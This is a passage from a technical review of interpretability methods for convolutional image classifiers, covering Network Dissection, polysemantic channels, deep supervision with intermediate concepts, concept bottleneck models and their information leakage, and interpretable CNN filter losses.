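However, this shows only that ReLU distinguishes the channels from their mixtures, not that it gives the channels meanings people can name. To test that, Godfrey and colleagues dissected three networks trained on ImageNet and rotated their features:

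- In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each residual block, the share of interpretable channels fell with rotation.
- In a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, the share stayed about the same.
- In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no such step at the end of its blocks, the share rose.

The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer channels that matched a concept, with or without rotation. This is good evidence that ReLU helps produce such channels, though ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in other ways.

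The results inside the residual blocks are harder to explain. The share of interpretable channels tended to rise with rotation there too, both in the modified ResNet-50 (main text) and in the ordinary one (appendix). The 80% loss in AlexNet therefore does not occur in every network, and a random mixture of channels can sometimes match human concepts better than the channels themselves do. For deep supervision, it may matter a good deal where in a block the supervised features come from.

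### Does the network use its detectors?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises three objections to Network Dissection. First, a channel that matches "snow" might have no effect on the final decision. Second, even in ResNet, only a small fraction of channels pass the 0.04 cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a detector. Third, many channels can match the same concept, as 37 do for "airplane" in one ResNet.

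The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues partly answers the first objection. They set channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all others. For ski resorts, the four most important channels were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four out of 512 lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only the top 20 left, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%.

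So the network relies on these channels to recognize ski resorts. The experiment doesn't prove that it relies on them *because* they respond to snow or trees, since a channel may also respond to other things. But the channels that mattered for many scenes tended to match concepts best, as one would expect if the network reused detectors for common objects.

### Training channels to be more or less selective

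Removing a channel shows what a finished network depends on, but not whether it needed to learn such a channel in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this for class selectivity, which is how strongly a channel favours one class over the others. They computed it as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's average response to the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average response to the other classes. If a channel averages 0.6 for cats, 0.2 for dogs and 0.1 for trucks, μ_rest is 0.15 and the selectivity is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. A channel that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

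Leavitt and Morcos multiplied the average selectivity of all channels by a factor that either rewarded or penalized it, and added the result to the training loss. They trained 20 networks from different random weights for each setting.

Penalizing selectivity reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes raised it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even with selectivity down to 0.12, the network was about as accurate as without the penalty. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points when selectivity was close to zero. A VGG-16 was slightly more sensitive, losing about half a point when selectivity fell to a fifth of its original value.

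Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried. The ResNet-18 fell to about 25% at the strongest setting.

The penalty might only have moved the selectivity from single channels into mixtures of channels, as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most class-selective mixture in each layer. This mixture generally became less selective too, so the penalty had removed some selectivity altogether. In the last two convolutional layers, though, its selectivity stayed about the same, so the penalty may mainly have redistributed selectivity there.

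These results suggest that a readable layer should not have one channel per class, or at least that forcing a network toward this is harmful. A companion loss doesn't require it, because a linear head can combine many unselective channels into a good class score. The results don't show that nameable channels are harmful. A channel can detect grass perfectly and still have low class selectivity, because many classes appear on grass.

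### Channels with several meanings

Network Dissection keeps only a channel's best-matching concept, so a channel that responds to two unrelated things can still count as a clean detector for one of them. Researchers call such channels polysemantic.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. To find such channels, they first looked for ones that contribute to the scores of at least two classes. A channel for fur might do this for several dog breeds without being polysemantic, so they then checked which channels in the layer below had caused the response. For each class, they listed the average contribution of every channel below and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point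 in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity for clocks and cauliflower was 0.47, just under their cut-off of 0.5.

They could also split the channel without changing the network's output. Suppose its input consists of a part A that matters mainly for clocks, a part B that matters mainly for cauliflower, and a remainder C. One new channel receives A + C, another receives B + C, and a third receives only C. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives A + B + C, the original channel.

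On average across the polysemantic channels found in this layer, the first new channel's response was 114% of the original channel's for its own class and −9% for the other class. The second new channel's were 125% and −21%. The method depends on class labels and may work less well in earlier layers, where companion losses usually act.

*VisionLogic* (2025) reports that in both a ResNet and a vision transformer, one learned feature can cover several visual concepts, and several features can cover the same concept. In one photograph, a single ResNet feature picked out both the tail and the paws of a squirrel.

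In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) argues that single channels in deep layers retain content from the whole scene. Shu sends a channel's response backwards through the frozen network to produce an image. In four convolutional networks, images from single channels showed both the main object and its background. When Shu combined the images using the classifier's positive and negative weights, much of the shared background cancelled out and the object stood out.

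If this is right, a label based on the strongest 0.5% of a channel's responses leaves out much of what the channel contains. But the method includes a small correction trained to reproduce the original photograph, which may make the images look more complete. Shu reports controls for this and also removed channels to link the images to the network's predictions. Still, seeing a background in a reconstruction is weaker evidence than seeing the output change when that background information is removed.

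People also seem to understand channels less well than tests with the most extreme images suggest. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people chose correctly about 80% of the time when the two new images were those with the strongest and weakest responses in ImageNet. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the images were slightly less extreme. A name that fits a channel's top images may therefore poorly describe how the channel usually behaves.

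### A controlled test

No published study seems to have applied Network Dissection to otherwise identical networks trained with and without companion losses. Sun and colleagues trained such networks, but they compared accuracy. *NeuroView* (2021) comes closest. It uses Network Dissection to label a network's channels, but it connects all of them to one linear classifier instead of putting a separate loss on each hidden layer.

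The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would train pairs of networks with the same architecture, starting weights, image order and training settings, adding companion losses to only one network in each pair. Both trunks would need the same dropout and batch normalization, since either can change the number of detectors. ImageNet or a large scene dataset would be better than CIFAR-10, because parts such as wheels cover very few pixels in a 32 × 32 image.

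Separating the effect of the heads from chance requires several pairs of networks with different random weights. Leavitt and Morcos's 20 runs per setting would be ideal, but even five pairs would be far better than the single pair in Lee and colleagues' figure.

The two networks in a pair should also be compared at equal accuracy. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to have features that worked better on other tasks, so a gain in detectors might just reflect a better network. One could compare the final versions and also saved copies from points in training where both networks were equally accurate. If the heads are phased out, it would make sense to dissect the network before and after.

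Every layer needs a Network Dissection score, because the layers below a head receive its gradient directly and those above may gain or lose detectors as a result. Repeating each measurement after a random rotation of the layer's activations would show whether the heads had aligned concepts with single channels or only made them easier to find in combinations of channels.

Finally, people should judge the channels without knowing which network they come from. The two-choice task is suitable, especially with less extreme images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds two tasks, predicting where in a new image a feature will respond and describing what the feature represents. Using 13,400 usable responses from 377 people, it found that the two tasks ranked six vision transformers similarly and that a model's interpretability did not correlate with its performance. It tested features extracted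 by a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, so its rankings may not hold for single channels.

Human ratings would be affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 responses for each of 84 channels, or 2,520 per model, so five pairs of networks would need 25,200. Their estimate of $25,000 for about 200,000 responses implies a cost of roughly $3,000, although scoring every layer thoroughly would cost more.

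The kinds of concept that supervised layers detect matter as much as the number. New detectors for wheels, fur and windows would mean that companion losses had made the features themselves easier to name. If the layers gained detectors only for the classes in the training labels, the companion losses would mainly have moved classification to an earlier layer.

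## Hidden layers trained on named concepts

Network Dissection searches a finished network for channels that match a concept. One can also choose the concepts first and train a hidden layer to predict them. This requires more labels, because someone must record both the species of the bird in a photograph and traits such as a striped chest. The advantage is that an early layer can be trained on a task it may be able to solve, whereas the companion losses of deeply-supervised nets train every layer to predict the image's single class label.

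### Supervising the steps towards an answer

In *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018), Li, Zia and colleagues trained a network to locate 36 parts of a car, such as the corners of the windshield. They attached four heads at increasing depths. The first predicts which way the car faces, the second which parts are visible, the third where the parts are in three dimensions, and the last where they are in the image.

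Li and colleagues define an intermediate concept as something that the answer to a later task determines. For example, a cup is always a container, so "container" is an intermediate concept for "cup". In the car tasks, the positions of a car's parts determine which way it faces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks fit the definition only approximately, because which parts are visible does not determine the exact orientation.

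For each training image x, the objective adds up the losses of m tasks:

Σᵢ λᵢ ℓᵢ(yᵢ, fᵢ(x))

Here yᵢ is the correct answer to task i, and the last one, yₘ, belongs to the main task. The prediction fᵢ(x) comes from a head on hidden layer dᵢ, so it depends only on the first dᵢ layers of the trunk and on the head's own weights. ℓᵢ is the loss of that head and λᵢ is its weight in the sum. In a network with N hidden layers, familiar kinds of training are special cases:

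- With m = 1, only the main task remains, which is ordinary training.
- With every dᵢ = N, all the heads sit on the last hidden layer. This is multi-task training.
- With m = N and every yᵢ equal to yₘ, each hidden layer has a head for the main task. This is a deeply-supervised net, apart from the thresholds that Lee and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues instead give each head a different task and place the heads in order, so that d₁ < d₂ < … < dₘ.

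### Hidden values that expose a wrong solution

A network with one hidden value and one output shows why this might help:

y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + b₂)

Suppose the true weights (w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂) are (3, 1, −2, −7), and the training data contain only the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Training might find the weights (1, 3, −1, −10) instead.

| Input | True hidden value | True output | Wrong hidden value | Wrong output |
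|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (new) | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (new) | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Both networks fit the training outputs perfectly, and only the hidden values tell them apart. A loss on the hidden value would rule out the wrong network before it met the inputs 4 and 5. (The paper prints the hidden values as 0, 0 and 1, which match neither set of weights, but the argument holds with the recomputed values.)

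The hidden values determine the first layer (w₁ = 3 and b₁ = −2) but not the second, so the network can still make mistakes. With w₂ = 1 and b₂ = −20, it has the correct hidden values and training outputs but incorrectly outputs 0 for the inputs 4 and 5.

Li and colleagues extend the idea to large networks by considering all the weight settings that fit the training data. Suppose there were 100 such settings and 40 also worked on new images. If a concept loss ruled out 30 of the 60 bad ones, the share of good ones would rise from 40% to 40/70, or 57%. This assumes that training is equally likely to end at any setting that fits, which is doubtful for real networks. Li and colleagues also argue that the network must predict the concept at an earlier layer than the main task. A concept head at the same depth or later could infer "container" from "cup", so the concept loss would not rule out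 any bad settings.

### Cars and coarse labels

Li and colleagues trained their car networks on 600,000 computer-generated images and tested them on real photographs. The table gives the percentage of parts located correctly on fully visible cars. A location predicted in the image counts as correct if its error is less than a tenth of the image's longer side.

| Training | In the image | In three dimensions |
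|---|---|---|
| Part positions only, at the last layer | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Part positions at every supervised layer | 45.2 | 68.3 |
| All four tasks at the last layer (multi-task) | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Four tasks in order | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Four tasks in reverse order | 30.4 | 54.8 |

The ordered network beat the multi-task network by a modest margin here, and by a larger one when the test included partly hidden cars (85.0% against 80.6% in the image). Both networks were trained on the same labels, so the advantage comes from where the heads were placed.

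The exact order of the tasks seems to matter less than giving the main task enough depth. When Li and colleagues swapped only the two middle tasks, accuracy on all cars barely changed, at 84.5%. Performance collapsed when they reversed the whole order, but that also put the hardest task on the earliest supervised layer, which left few layers to solve it.

Heads that predicted the final positions from early layers made the results much worse in this test. On a second set of car photographs, they lowered the share of correct predictions only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.4%. Training on the ordered concepts still helped there, raising the share to 81.8%.

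CIFAR-100 has a simpler concept to train on, the broader group (one of 20) that each of its 100 classes belongs to. Li and colleagues trained layer 16 of a 20-layer network to predict this group. The error on the 100 classes was 22.46%, compared with 23.31% without the broad labels and 23.26% with both kinds of label at the last layer. The gain of 0.85 points is small (it is roughly 0.6 in the paper's text), and each figure appears to come from a single network.

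In a control experiment, every training image received a random broad label, and the error rose to 27.53%. But a network can only memorize such labels, because they are unrelated to what the image shows. Assigning whole classes to random groups would have better tested whether the groups need to be meaningful.

These experiments measure accuracy, not whether people can read the hidden layers. People can read the orientation head's output, but the channels beneath it may be as hard to read as before. The head averages each feature map and passes all the averages to a fully connected layer, which can compensate for a rotation of the channels.

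### Sending the decision through the concepts

The trunk can also bypass a side head, because the later layers never receive the head's output. If a person corrects the orientation head's prediction from "left" to "right", the predicted part positions stay the same.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the network into two parts. The first part predicts the concepts from the image, and its last layer has exactly one output per concept. The second part predicts the final answer from those outputs alone.

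Take a bottleneck that distinguishes two sparrows, Savannah and Le Conte's, by two concepts. Suppose training has produced this score for Savannah:

score = 3 × (striped chest) − 2 × (warm-coloured chest)

For one photograph, the first part of the network outputs 0.1 for "striped chest" and 0.4 for "warm-coloured chest". The score is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 38% for Savannah, so the network predicts Le Conte's. A birdwatcher sees stripes on the chest and changes the 0.1 to 1. The score becomes 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, the probability rises to 90%, and the prediction changes to Savannah. Koh and colleagues call editing a concept's value in this way an intervention.

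With a side head, the same correction would have left the probability at 38%. With the bottleneck, we can therefore see which numbers produced the decision and what would have happened if one of them had been different, which a side head cannot show. The bottleneck is also easier to edit than an ordinary layer with a probe. A probe may find a mixture of channels that predicts "striped chest", but changing that mixture may change other things too.

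Each concept also has its own output and its own loss. Rotating the outputs would mix stripes with colour and raise the concept loss, so training favors one concept per output. However, the bottleneck does not guarantee that an output labelled "striped chest" contains only information about stripes.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- **Independent.** The first part learns to predict the concepts, and the second part learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
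- **Sequential.** The first part learns as before. The second part then learns from the first part's predictions, so it can adapt to their errors.
- **Joint.** Both parts train together on the loss of the final answer plus λ times the concept losses. The error at the output can therefore reshape the concept layer.

A very small λ makes joint training resemble ordinary training, while a very large one makes it resemble the sequential scheme.

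They tested the schemes on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in photographs from the CUB dataset, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee column gives the root mean square error of the grade, and the bird column gives the share of photographs misclassified.

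| Training | Knee | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts in a side head | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where doctors define the grade by the same signs used as concepts. With a quarter of the training data, the sequential model did about as well as an ordinary network with all of it. On the birds, every bottleneck was less accurate than an ordinary network, and the side head did best. A side head is therefore a reasonable choice for anyone who wants only accuracy.

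The bottlenecks also predicted the concepts better than linear probes on an ordinary network did. Their average error per bird attribute was about 3%, compared with 9% for the probes, so the ordinary network had not made all of these concepts easy to read.

To simulate corrections by an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models benefited most when all the concepts were corrected, because their second part had been trained on true labels. In a joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01, the corrections slightly increased the error. That model's concept outputs had drifted away from the concepts, and its second part had learned to rely on the other information they contained.

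The concepts made the bird models less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training.

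### Concept values that carry extra information

Suppose a joint model outputs 0.95 for "striped chest" on one striped species and 0.75 on another. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that one can no longer interpret the output as the probability that the concept is present.

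*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the final answer, c the concepts as plain yes or no, ĉ their predicted values with decimals, and H the uncertainty that remains, in bits. If the yes-or-no concepts leave four equally likely species, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the decimals narrow these down to two, it falls to 1 bit, so 1 bit has leaked.

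In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks with only one concept each on the knee X-rays. For one of the concepts, the error was 0.80 for a model given the concept's true value, 0.79 for an independent bottleneck, and 0.44 for a joint bottleneck. A joint model with all ten concepts did only slightly better, with an error of 0.42. The joint bottleneck's single number, though labelled as one clinical sign, evidently carried much of the network's information about the grade.

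Separate training reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise, because the final answer does not influence how the first part learns. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found leakage even with sequential training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the correct answer to both was always "no". A second network could still use the two outputs to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The outputs were never exactly zero, and how much a digit looked like a four gave some information about which digit it was.

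Concept whitening tries to remove the overlap between concepts directly. It makes a layer's dimensions uncorrelated, then rotates them so that examples of a chosen concept score highest along one dimension. Ordinary training might leave this rotation arbitrary. But even when two quantities are uncorrelated, one can help predict the other. For example, if v is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, v and v² have a correlation of zero, yet v determines v². Mahinpei and colleagues applied concept whitening to digits and could still predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions.

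A more drastic remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way to impose a real bottleneck. Rounding removes the decimals, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about an image, just as the answers to enough arbitrary questions can identify a person.

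### Is some leakage useful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model needs some leakage whenever its list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, nobody can reliably identify a reptile from a list that omits scales. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model that added 500 unnamed outputs to those concepts reached 73.3%.

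Extra outputs of this kind can make corrections useless, because the second part may learn to ignore the concepts. To encourage it to use them, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error of the final answer when the true labels replace all the predicted concepts. With this loss, corrections improved the model's accuracy, and the model predicted the concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did.

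Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent bottlenecks with different random starts. Without the added loss, the two models shared only 2.0.

This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but a less convincing defense of readability. The top five weights leave out the combined effect of 500 unnamed outputs, which must matter a great deal if they add 26 percentage points of accuracy. A person can still change the decision by correcting "striped chest", but can no longer explain it by reading the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same list gives an equally partial account of the birds and is much less accurate. That is true, but the leak-free model's list is complete as an account of what the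 model did.

Newer designs may reduce the need to choose. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how concepts depend on one another and checks for leakage with two tests. The first shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model relies on their meaning. The second supplies the true concepts and checks that accuracy does not fall. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier model that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

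### Concepts predicted from the wrong place

A concept output can depend on the wrong part of the image even if it is accurate and free of leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had nearly the same map. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps can mislead.

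*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by covering parts of the bird. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the predicted value by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was covered, presumably from the head and body.

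Much of this comes from how the birds were labeled. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a bird photographed from behind may still be labeled "striped chest". A network can predict these labels by recognizing the species and outputting the attributes that go with it. It was meant to infer the species from the attributes, and the concept values would not show that it had done the reverse.

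*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) shows that better labels can fix the problem, at least in simple images. Each image contained three playing cards, and each of the 52 possible cards had its own concept. When the cards varied freely, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. In another version, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network had no way to learn which was which, and the relevance for most concepts fell in the wrong places.

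The remedy is harder to apply to real images. On chest X-rays with separate labels for each image, the share of relevance inside the regions that radiologists had outlined stayed below 40%. These labels were extracted automatically from medical reports and contained errors. Even so, the results on the cards suggest a quick check before training for concepts that almost always occur together.

### The cost of labels

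Koh and colleagues admit that the need for concept labels is a drawback. In medicine, they suggest, it may take a doctor little effort to note a few more signs on an X-ray they are already examining, and the smaller number of X-rays needed could make up for the extra work. Concept labels can also come from rendered images. Li and colleagues marked the parts on 472 digital car models by hand, and the software could then calculate the parts' position and visibility in every image. This works for orientation and geometry but would not help with labeling bone spurs.

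A cheaper method uses a language model to propose the concepts and a second model, trained to match text with images, to estimate which ones an image shows. The results can be poor. Furby and colleagues cite an image that was assigned the concept "long tail with white stripes" although the bird's tail was out of sight. In tests by Raman and colleagues, a model of this kind identified bird species more accurately than an ordinary bottleneck (74.6% against 67.1%), but covering the part a concept refers to had almost the same effect as covering a different part.

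*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine labels can differ noticeably from expert labels, depending on the task, and that how accurately a model predicts its concepts is only weakly linked to other measures of their quality. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes refining machine-generated concepts with a small number of annotations. For now, it is best to treat a bottleneck's machine labels as guesses about what each output means and check them against at least a sample of human labels.

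### What happens when people use the concepts

Koh and colleagues took their corrections from a file of true labels, but real people make mistakes and may not correct anything. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions with help from a bottleneck model. Seven changed concept values. Their accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the others, but the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The changes usually made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's own diagnosis.

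In the same paper, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw the concepts played better than those who saw only the advice, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). Changing the concepts did not significantly improve play further.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger studies, with 705 people in all. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Each person saw ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

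| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and six concepts that people could edit | 83 | 83 |

On the sparrow task, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no help. But neither was significantly better than showing the model's predicted answer alone, on either task. The concepts did help in one important case, when the model misjudged an email. People who saw fixed concepts were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

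On the sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and only 5% of the correct ones. However, about a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raised accuracy in the sparrow group to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). The people who chose to edit may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, since the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, where the concepts were vaguer. A better test would require a randomly chosen half of the participants to check every concept before answering.

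## Interpretable CNNs: a loss on each filter

Concept labels are expensive, and a linear head that predicts the class does not favor channels that people can name. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, try to avoid both problems by adding a loss to every channel of a high layer. The loss pushes each channel to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. Nobody labels the parts or chooses them in advance, and training uses the same class labels as an ordinary network.

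The method assumes that if a part is in the image, its detector's feature map should have one compact peak at the part and nothing elsewhere. For images of other classes, the map should be blank.

### Templates for a part

A template is a grid of the same size as the feature map that describes an ideal response. An n × n map has n² positive templates, one for each position where the part might be. In each of them, a cell that is d steps from the part's position, counted horizontally and vertically, has the value

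τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.5/n² and β to 4. On a 14 × 14 map, the template is then positive within three steps of the peak, a diamond covering 25 of the 196 cells, and negative elsewhere. A separate negative template, with the value −τ everywhere, represents an image without the part.

To compare a map x with a template T, one multiplies them cell by cell and adds the products, which gives a match score s(x, T). The scores become probabilities:

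p(x|T) = exp(s(x, T)) / Z_T

where Z_T is the sum of exp(s(x, T)) over the channel's maps for all training images. The filter loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

With the settings above, every template has the same prior probability p(T), and p(x) is the average of p(x|T) over the templates. The loss is low when each map fits one template much better than the others and different maps fit different templates.

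### A map with four cells

On a 2 × 2 map, τ is 0.125. Each positive template has 0.125 at the part's position and −0.125 in the other three cells. The table gives match scores for four maps. The first three maps have the same total response.

| Map (top row / bottom row) | Top-left template | Top-right template | Either bottom template | Negative template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0 / 0, 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
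| 8, 8 / 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 4, 4 / 4, 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first map clearly fits one position. The second fits two positions equally well, and the third fits all four.

The loss depends on a channel's maps for the whole training set. Suppose the set has five photographs, four of cats and one of a truck. A good channel has a single peak of 16 for each cat, in a different cell each time, and a blank map for the truck. For the top-left template, the exponentials are 7.39 for the matching cat, 0.14 for each of the other three and 1 for the truck, which sum to 8.80. The matching cat therefore gets a probability of 7.39/8.80 = 0.84. Repeating this for the other templates gives a loss of −0.91. The lowest possible value is −log 5, or about −1.61.

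| Channel | Loss |
|---|---|
| One peak of 16 for each cat, blank for the truck | −0.91 |
| Two peaks of 8 for each cat, along a different side of the map each time, blank for the truck | −0.22 |
| A response of 4 in every cell for all five photographs | 0 |
| One peak of 16 for each cat and also for the truck | −0.89 |
| One peak of 32 for each cat, blank for the truck | −1.46 |

The second channel might respond to both the head and the legs of a cat, and its loss is much higher than the first channel's. Rotating the channels produces two-peaked maps like this one by mixing a head channel with a leg channel. The filter loss therefore favors single channels over their mixtures, which the loss of a linear head cannot do.

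The fourth channel is hardly worse than the first, because the formula contains no class labels. Zhang and colleagues bring in the labels when they approximate the gradient, by assigning each channel to the class whose images activate it most. For images of that class, they use the positive template centred on the strongest response, and for all other images they use the negative template. The truck would get the negative template, and training would lower the channel's responses to it.

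The last channel lowers its loss by doubling its responses, without locating anything better. This may partly explain why responses grew so much in practice. In one VGG-16, the average peak response to a channel's own class was 40.5 without the filter loss and 948.9 with it. The response to other classes grew by a smaller factor, from 12.9 to 81.5, so the channels also became more selective.

The method's second component is a mask. During training and testing, the network multiplies each map by the positive template centred on the map's strongest response and replaces negative results with zero. Later layers therefore receive only the peak and its surroundings.

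### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks. They applied the filter loss and mask to each network's top convolutional layer and to a new convolutional layer above it. They started from weights trained on ImageNet and trained further on three sets of animal photographs with labelled parts, using the part labels only for evaluation. Most of the networks were trained to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images.

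They report three different quantities:

- **Part interpretability** adapts the overlap score of Network Dissection. For each channel and part, it is the share of images containing the part in which the channel's strong responses overlap with it by more than 0.2. A channel's score is the one for its best part.
- **Location instability** measures how much the distance between the channel's peak and a landmark, such as the head, varies from image to image. It is a standard deviation, divided by the image's diagonal, so lower is better.
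- **Classification accuracy** is the percentage of images classified correctly.

The table compares ordinary and interpretable networks on the six animals of the PASCAL VOC Part dataset, with a separate network for each animal.

| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
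| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

For VGG-16, the drop in instability corresponds to a change from about 44 pixels to 30 in a 224 × 224 image. The network's accuracy fell by 3.27 percentage points, which more than tripled its error, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

When one network had to distinguish all six animals, accuracy rose instead. With a softmax output, it went from 89.71% to 91.60% in VGG-16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% in VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving channels clear meanings early in training makes the rest of training easier. The extra layer may also have helped, since the ordinary networks in this comparison lacked it.

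Leavitt and Morcos, by contrast, found that rewarding class selectivity always lowered accuracy. The number of classes may explain some of the difference. Six animal classes can easily share 512 channels, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would have about half a channel each. In a longer version of the work, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that many classes would require either many more channels or some loss of accuracy.

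### The loss or the mask?

The longer version adds comparisons with an ordinary network that has one more ordinary layer and with a network that has the masks but no filter loss. The figures are location instability on the same six animals.

| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Masks only | Masks and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
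| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

On this measure, adding the filter loss to the masks brings almost no further improvement. The mask does not move a map's highest response, so the masks' improvement must come from how the network learns when later layers receive only the area around each peak. On the bird photographs, the added ordinary layer alone accounts for 40% to 66% of the total drop in instability.

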